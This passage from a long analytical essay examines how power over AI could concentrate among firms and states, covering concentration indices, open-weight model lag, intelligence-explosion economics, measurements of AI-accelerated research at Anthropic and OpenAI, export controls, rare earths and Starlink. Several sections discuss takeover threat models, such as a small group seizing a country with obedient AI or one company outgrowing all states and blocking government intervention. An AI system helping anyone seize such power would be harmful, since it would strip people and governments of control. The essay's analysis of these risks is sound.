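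*Artificial Intelligence* also counts the organisations that release frontier models and arrives at an even lower index, around 490 for 2025. The count includes 164 models from that year, far more than could be among the most capable at any one time, and gives them all equal weight. The low index is good evidence that many organisations can build useful models, but little evidence of how many can build the best.

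The paper calculates no index for applications, the products built on models. Chat assistants, coding tools and drone software do not compete in one market. But many application makers rent the model inside their product, so a government could choose among hundreds of products and still depend on a few developers. It may also depend on a cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that 20 to 25 per cent of the 2025 usage revenue from Anthropic's models came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

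### Firms and states

Grouping firms by home country before squaring the shares changes the results. The table does this with figures from *Artificial Intelligence* and Epoch AI.

| Layer | Index by firm | Index by home state | Leading states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced circuit-printing machines | 10,000 | 10,000 | Netherlands 100% |
| AI chip design, April–June 2026 | 4,600 | 9,300 | United States 97% |
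| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | at least 1,150 | at least 5,000 | United States at least 71% |
| Frontier models released, 2025 | 490 | 4,000 | China 48%, United States 41% |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,150 | 5,400 | China 66%, United States 33% |

Chip design is almost as concentrated by state as gallium production, so part of the rise in concentration from chips to minerals in *Artificial Intelligence* comes from the change in the unit of analysis. The paper gives a higher index of concentration by state for frontier models, 5,539 for 2026, but that figure is based on only 23 models released by July.

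The United States leads by far in hardware. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the three largest American owners. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. By one estimate, over 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That is about half a per cent of a world total equivalent to 20 million H100s, so smuggling on that scale would not close the gap. BTW Media reports that Chinese chipmakers have taken 41 per cent of their home market for AI accelerators, but Tom's Hardware puts them five to ten years behind Nvidia and AMD in data-centre chips.

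Chinese developers nevertheless released more frontier models than American ones in 2025, on the paper's broad count. A country can evidently compete in models with much less hardware than its rival. The 66 per cent of OpenRouter activity that went to Chinese models is weaker evidence of Chinese power. These models are open-weight, so whoever runs a copy on a server in Texas holds that copy, and Beijing cannot switch it off.

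Tugendhat and Ahlberg argue in *The Two Empires of AI* that only the United States and China have sovereign AI, meaning that they can build and run advanced systems without anyone else's permission. They say this requires a small pool of elite researchers, large amounts of electricity, and investors who can wait years for a return. Britain has the researchers but lacks the other two, and its best-known AI company, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. But the United States doesn't meet their definition either, because American companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and mostly South Korean memory chips.

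Several layers of AI production are highly concentrated, but a different company dominates each one, so no single company controls AI. Several of these companies could block production, but none could carry it out alone. ASML, for example, could stop supplying TSMC with new machines, but its monopoly does not enable it to build an AI system of its own. Influence would become much more concentrated if one government could direct all of these companies.

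The mineral data also suggest that countries that dominate a mineral's supply can lose that position. *Artificial Intelligence* finds that mining is more concentrated than reserves for every mineral with known reserves, and that refining is more concentrated still wherever the paper measures it. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. Most of this concentration comes from where refineries have been built, and other countries could build their own, although that would take years.

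### Open-weight models, changing leaders and falling prices

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. If Norland withdrew its company's model, Sudria could switch to an open-weight model about as good as the best closed model from four months earlier. The developer cannot take back an open-weight model once others have copied it, so Sudria would keep at least that level of ability. This supports Naam's view that open-weight models make a monopoly less likely.

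The estimate averages many tests, so it can hide a longer lag in a field that matters to a dispute, such as cyberattack. Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, so a company with a better private model would have a longer lead than the estimate implies. The lag could also grow if the developers of open-weight models stopped publishing them. How much a four-month gap matters depends on the speed of progress, which could rise if AI automates research, as the next section discusses.

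The lead among closed models has also passed from one company to another. OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it on a widely used public ranking, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all held first place since. But all three companies are American, so a foreign government in a dispute with Washington would gain little from these changes.

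The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A poor government or a small firm can therefore soon afford last year's abilities. But the hardware for running models at scale has not become cheaper in the same way. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in 2026 as demand outran supply.

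### Ownership and adoption

Even if only a few people held the best AI, their state might not gain much from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, across their whole economy, whereas the more familiar theory is that they rise by dominating a new industry and collecting its profits. According to Ding, general-purpose technologies raise productivity only after many industries have reorganised around them, which takes decades, and the advantage goes to the state that trains enough ordinary engineers to make those changes.

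He tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France was strong in science, but Britain had a wide pool of mechanics who could use new machinery across many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics and much of the semiconductor industry by the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread further through the economy.

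If AI follows the same pattern, a country with the world's best laboratory could still fall behind a country with better-trained engineers and second-best models. China's large share of model releases and America's share of chips would then be poor guides to either country's future strength. A laboratory's few leaders could not bring about the change alone, because it depends on decisions in thousands of firms, schools and government offices.

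Ding's thesis rests on three cases, which is a small sample. It concerns long-run economic growth, so it bears most directly on wealth, one of the factors in the first premise. Using AI for force, persuasion or strategic advice may require much less adoption across the economy. For example, a foreign ministry could use a model to prepare for next month's talks even if most businesses had not yet learned to use one.

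The strongest reply to Ding is that the owner of advanced AI could withhold it from others. Britain could only briefly stop foreigners from copying its machines, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to sell access, and developers already offer some frontier models only to selected customers. Advanced AI might also do the work of the engineers whose training takes so long, so the state with the best AI could spread it fastest. Withholding a model would reduce the customer revenue that pays for much of a developer's compute. A government that wanted exclusive use might have to compensate the company for lost sales or force it to comply.

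The side with more chips would have an advantage even if everyone had the same model. Suppose each working copy of an expert-level system needs the equivalent of ten H100s. Norland, with 5 million, could run 500,000 copies at once, while Sudria, with 50,000, could run 5,000. Sudria's 5,000 copies would be plenty for drafting a negotiating position, but the difference would matter far more if Norland's copies were searching the software of Sudria's power grid for weaknesses and Sudria's were trying to find and repair them first.

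## Whether a small lead would grow into a lasting one

If open-weight models stay only about four months behind the best closed ones, few people will have any given level of AI to themselves for long. The gap might widen for two main reasons. One is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The other is that if AI and robots can do people's work, a country can manufacture its own workforce, and its growth rate may rise as its economy gets bigger.

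Either process could give someone a lead large enough to overcome the combined resistance of all rivals. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for enough superiority to dominate the whole world. Amodei's warning depends heavily on this possibility. He thinks that only comparable AI can protect a state against powerful AI, so every defence requires a balance of power in AI, and a self-reinforcing lead would destroy that balance.

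### What happens to a lead as growth speeds up

If two countries follow the same growth path six months apart, and output grows exponentially at a continuous rate of g per year, the leader always produces e^(g/2) times as much as the follower. If output doubles every year, for example, the leader always produces about 1.4 times as much.

The ratio changes if the growth rate itself rises. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. In suitable units, output then follows the curve

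**y = 1/(T − t)**

where t is the current date and T is a fixed date at which the formula gives infinite output. The follower produces 1/(T − t + 0.5), so the leader outproduces it by 1 + 0.5/(T − t) to 1.

| Time before T | Leader's growth rate at that moment, per year | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 1,000% | 6 to 1 |

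The follower stays exactly half a year behind, but its relative position worsens because output grows by a larger factor each half-year. If growth were slower than exponential, the leader's relative advantage would shrink. For example, if output were proportional to the square of the time since the start, a leader half a year ahead would have 1.23 times the follower's output after 5 years and 1.05 times after 20.

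No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so growth has to leave this curve before T. Suppose the leader hits a ceiling a tenth of a year before T and stops growing. At that point it produces six times as much as the follower, but the follower reaches the same ceiling half a year later and their outputs are equal. The leader produces more than three times as much as the follower for only about five months. To stay ahead, it would have to use those months to do something its rivals could not reverse, such as buying most of the world's chips or sabotaging other laboratories.

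### How AI research could feed on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists this as the origin of the term. But machines can improve their successors without setting off an explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

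Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what else an explosion requires. They ask how much faster research would go if algorithms became 1 per cent more efficient, so that developers needed about 1 per cent less compute to reach the same level of ability, while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. If the pace of further improvement rises by more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates by itself. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, the growth rate falls and the acceleration fizzles out. (On the curve in the table, the pace rises by 2 per cent.)

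This number is the sum of two effects. The first is that past discoveries can make later ones easier, or harder because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then do more of the research. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first effect alone is well below 1, so these industries need ever more researchers to keep growth steady. If the first effect were 0.4 in AI, the second would have to be more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1.

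Nobody has properly measured how much a more capable model increases research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large the increase would have to be for the feedback loop to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. To sustain the loop, that 0.065-point gain must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per full point.

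Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at roughly 9 per cent a point. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. The engineers probably overestimated, which would put the true figure below 9 per cent a point, but the figure also seems to be rising as models improve.

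In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call this calibration a loose first draft. They write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that amplify it. The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the number is near 1. Progress can be fast while the number is still below 1, perhaps because a company is hiring or buying chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

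### Measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI

Most evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) describes this evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases, and warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

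To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude examined how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Both the data and the ratings therefore came from Anthropic or its own product. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If Claude finished a quarter of all the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only a third faster.

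Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report from the same month, found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. METR has since found an acceleration close to that. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and examining compute data and the results of unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3, so its estimate doesn't contradict the system card. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant, and does not think growth in compute explains it.

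METR's study is better evidence than the index, but Anthropic still controlled what the public could see. The company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledges that readers must trust METR's judgement more than usual. The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own set of tests, which favour tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. In informal polls, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If they were roughly right, most of that gain did not turn into better models.

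In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress would keep rising as the models improve, so a doubled pace alone doesn't count as one. How much a doubled pace helps the leader depends on whether rivals speed up too. If a rival starts four months behind and only the leader moves at 1.9 times the old pace, after a year the leader is ahead by about 15 months of progress at the old pace. If both speed up on the same day, the gap in ability stays the same, but the rival reaches the leader's current level in about two months instead of four.

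OpenAI's figures suggest that Anthropic's rivals are speeding up too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. One of its charts, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces, shows a researcher's median daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These are all OpenAI's own measurements, and the first two show how much its staff use AI, not how much they gain from it.

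METR has also tested AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Six AI models then tried to improve on an advanced version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1 per cent improvement, so they would gain only about 4 per cent with the same budget. The AI models could not easily find gains that people had missed in this test, although it covers one small part of AI research.

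### What could slow the leader down

People's attention already limits how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, from the company's data, that AI agents there spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, so even an infinitely fast agent would shorten a session by only about 20 per cent. Staff can run several agents at once, and by August an employee's agents were working six times as many hours as the employee. But people still have to check the results, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The review bottleneck would disappear if the company trusted AI to review its own work.

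AI may also run out of easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare a research agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest for people. If AI can improve only some parts of the research process, the other parts soon limit the overall gain. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost falls by half, and AI can't reduce it further. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

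Experiments need chips as well as ideas. By one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If more thinking cannot replace experiments, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024, but the results were inconclusive. Some evidence also suggests that past algorithmic progress has mostly benefited very large training runs. If so, a laboratory with excellent algorithms but a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop improving.

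Adding more chips requires factories and electricity. Developers also need permission to build data centres, and local opposition in the United States led them to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

These physical limits would slow an intelligence explosion, but they wouldn't necessarily help rivals catch up. A rival can copy a stolen algorithm in minutes but needs years to build a data centre. If compute limits everyone's progress, the company or country with the most of it keeps its advantage, although that advantage grows slowly.

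A lead that grew quickly might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely in work whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A government with such a lead could be far better than its rivals at finding weaknesses in software but hardly better at judging whether a foreign president is bluffing.

### From faster research to faster growth

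In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. While AI's share of research is small, this growth adds little to the total. For example, if AI did a thousandth as much research as people and its work grew tenfold in a year, while people's grew by 4 per cent, the total would grow by only about 5 per cent. If AI already did as much as people, the total would grow more than fivefold at the same growth rates.

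The argument assumes that AI can replace human researchers and that current trends continue until AI matches those researchers and for some time afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute grows more than thirtyfold a year, from bigger training runs and better methods. That figure includes a threefold gain from improvements after training, which Anthropic estimated informally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that need expensive or slow experiments, such as drug development.

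If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about how much AI would speed up progress, a half-year lead would contain five years of progress at the old pace. Parliaments and alliances would still need months to agree on a response, so the technology might have changed again by the time a rival state was ready. One danger MacAskill and Moorhouse list is a takeover by whoever controls the most capable AI. To prevent it, they recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

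Ideas are only part of economic growth. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek describe how AI could also let capital "self-replicate". Factories today need people to run them, and people take about 20 years to grow up. If robots could run the factories and build more robots, output could go directly into adding labour, which could then produce more output.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson gives every country the same curve of rising growth and lets them differ only in starting size. At first he also assumes that they don't trade or copy each other's technology. The largest country then grows faster than the rest, and would eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking any other country. If one economy starts at twice the size of another, it produces 11 times as much as the smaller one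 by the time it has grown tenfold.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent alone if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. A share can't rise eightfold from 25 per cent, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3.

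No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to reproduce ASML's chip-making machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the relative sizes of their economies unchanged. An economy that doubled every year could recover quickly, so he thinks a government might accept the loss, or threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms.

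Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect human-level AI to accelerate growth much. In August 2026 MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that American output per head would grow by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person bet $240,000 against it. At those odds, MacAskill's side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 per cent.

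### Leaks and imitation

Davidson considers copying the most serious objection to his argument, because a follower can adopt what the leader had to discover. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for long periods by doing this. AI may be especially easy to imitate. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single graph of its performance helped others build similar systems. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, spies can steal designs, and engineers can take apart a robot they have bought.

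Selling AI abroad would spread the technology further. In Davidson's example, an American AI directs workers in existing German factories to make better machines, and those machines would be in Germany. American companies would compete for such business because most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. To stop the spread, the US government would have to forbid sales that make the United States richer.

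Some technological leads have lasted and others have not. Britain's income per head was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). A lead can therefore last for two centuries when the follower lacks the means to copy the technology. But the states most likely to resist the leader in AI already have engineers, factories and laboratories, so they are more like Japan, which caught up, than Mali.

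So far the leading models have converged. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers, while Alibaba's scored 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. On that scale, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's only about 61 per cent of the time. But votes on everyday questions may not reveal large differences on harder tasks, and the ranking leaves out models that companies have not made public.

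Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He names two ways this might happen. The United States and its allies might extend their export controls on chips to keep advanced AI from authoritarian states, or a Chinese bloc might do the same to them. Alternatively, a small group might seize power in the leading country, run the government and economy with obedient AI, and block any sale that helped a rival. In the second case, the group would first gain control at home, which would make the country's lasting lead possible.

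A plateau would still let other countries catch up, unless the leader had already taken something they could not get back. Davidson suggests solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead could keep its advantage even after other countries had the same technology.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, the scenario closest to a small group holding the lead. A company can refuse sales that help its rivals more easily than a country can. But it would need a monopoly on frontier AI and more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories would pass $400 trillion in nine months if they doubled every month (2⁹ = 512). It would take almost nine years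 if they doubled about once a year, as Davidson expects soon after human-level AI. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible if an intelligence explosion comes first. The company would also have to persuade its own government not to step in, or prevent it from doing so, while it built an industrial base larger than any state's.

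## Leverage over states that depend on foreign chips, networks and models

Several companies and countries already control something that other states need and cannot quickly replace, though none can yet outgrow the rest of the world. Controlling such a chokepoint lets them threaten to cut off supply. Whether Norland could win its dam by threatening to cut off Sudria's AI models or chips depends on how long Sudria could manage without them and what it could withhold in return.

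### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that globalisation concentrated power, although many scholars had expected it to spread power out because states that trade with each other all have something to lose. As a network grows, newcomers tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that dislikes SWIFT can't easily leave, because it would have to persuade the banks it deals with to leave too.

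A state with authority over a hub can bar others from using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from whatever passes through it. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications behind world trade and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

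The theory applies only under certain conditions:

- A few hubs carry most of the network's traffic. The oil market doesn't qualify, because buyers can choose among many sellers.
- The state has physical or legal authority over the hubs. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States needed European agreement to cut anyone off.
- The state has agencies and laws that let it use this authority. The United States collected vast amounts of data from its internet companies, but it had no means of making them exclude other countries.
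- The states it cuts off have no quick substitute.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes leverage over dependent states as a bargaining advantage. This advantage does not amount to control of the outcome, since the other side may have advantages of its own.

AI models that run on their developer's servers fit the theory well. Every request passes through the developer, who can examine or refuse it. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a user in China using Claude to work on an undersea weapons system, and that the company says it disrupted an Iranian plot to target American warships. Anthropic could not have monitored these users if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

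*Artificial Intelligence* argues that the danger in an upstream chokepoint for a physical input is losing the input altogether, because a higher price hardly matters. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip less than 1 per cent more expensive, but without gallium the manufacturer might be unable to make the chip.

### American controls on AI chips

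On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security revised the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Washington can also require a licence for some goods made in foreign factories with American technology, under rules that the bureau widened in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

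The United States used the original controls to try to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. It made no demands of China and did not need its agreement, so the low success rate of military threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is a poor guide to this case. A policy of denial fails when the target gets the goods, or something as good, by another route.

Chinese companies have tried several ways around American export controls on chips, including smuggling chips and renting computing power in South-East Asia. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The article also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese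 developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. He made the claim on social media, so it needs confirmation.

Domestic chips have been a slower remedy. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. He expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* notes that it fits the company's record of repeatedly failing to train a model on Huawei hardware and going back to Nvidia's.

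American policy changed in December 2025, when President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is less powerful than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but about six times as powerful as the best chip the company had previously designed for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and it may ship no more than half as many chips to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each batch. The exporter must also list remote users in China, Russia and six other places, so Washington learns who is using the chips.

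China itself then restricted the chips. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but they had received none. One of Khaleej Times' sources attributed this to guidance from Beijing. In July the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent eventually received about 10,000 each. Khaleej Times gives the number each firm was allowed to buy as 75,000, while Tom's Hardware gives it as up to 100,000. According to Tom's Hardware, China's planning agency approves each purchase and makes companies keep most of the chips outside the mainland.

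Nvidia has since stopped the shipments without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Chinese customers bought $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only about 100,000 chips, so the 600,000 may include earlier sales or chips that customers had not yet paid for.

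On 16 November 2026 Washington extended the controls to rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at roughly 750 H100 chips. Chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them, so the rule could help Washington gather information (the panopticon effect) as well as deny access (the chokepoint effect).

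The controls probably account for some of China's shortage of computing power, but Chinese models are only months behind American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched American systems that were about two months old. Neither figure measures the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them.

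### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electric vehicles, guidance systems and advanced chips. China's Ministry of Commerce decides who may export them from China. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts China's share of world refining at about 70 per cent, whereas *Artificial Intelligence* reports a concentration index for processing that implies a share of about 90 per cent. With either share, China could cause serious trouble for buyers by restricting exports.

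In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for new American restrictions on chips. After Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In October it copied American export law by extending its controls to foreign companies. They would need Chinese permission to export goods containing even 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare-earth material, and China would refuse permission for military users, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025).

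Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea about three weeks after China announced its October rules. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, a late-September rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. It also dropped the threatened tariff and cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent. China cancelled an extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods. The table shows what happened to the export controls.

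| Export control | Introduced | Status under the truce |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 November 2026, then to 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | Still in force |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths | April 2025 | Still in force |
| Wider Chinese rules on rare earths and batteries | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 November 2026, then to 10 January 2027 |
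| American Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended to 9 November 2026 unless extended |

The dates come from the two governments' notices, including one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), and from Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

This is the best evidence among these cases that a chokepoint can win a concession from a powerful state. The American government gave up a new export control within weeks, and building a refinery would have taken far longer. But much of the deal only returned both countries to their early September positions, and China had to suspend its own new rules. China also gained a tariff cut, though the two governments were bargaining over several other matters at the time.

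China did not get the best American chips. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that Trump said after the truce that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would still not go to China. He approved the H200 a month later, but that is hard to attribute to rare earths, because Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for such a change for months and Beijing then kept most of the chips out.

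The truce also gave American companies time to stockpile and find other suppliers. Chinese rare-earth exports rose by 75 per cent between September and October 2025, after three months of decline. Building new refineries takes longer than stockpiling. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) reported that China supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024 and that no Western project was likely to produce it on a large scale within a year. China therefore still had leverage when it extended the suspensions in November 2026, this time for only two months. Washington still announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods the same week.

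### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet network owned by the American company SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. It began operating in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, after a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for help on social media. The Ukrainian army came to depend on it to communicate and fly drones. Musk could therefore affect the war by deciding where the network worked.

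In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, but they lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. In both versions, Musk decided whether Ukraine could carry out the attack.

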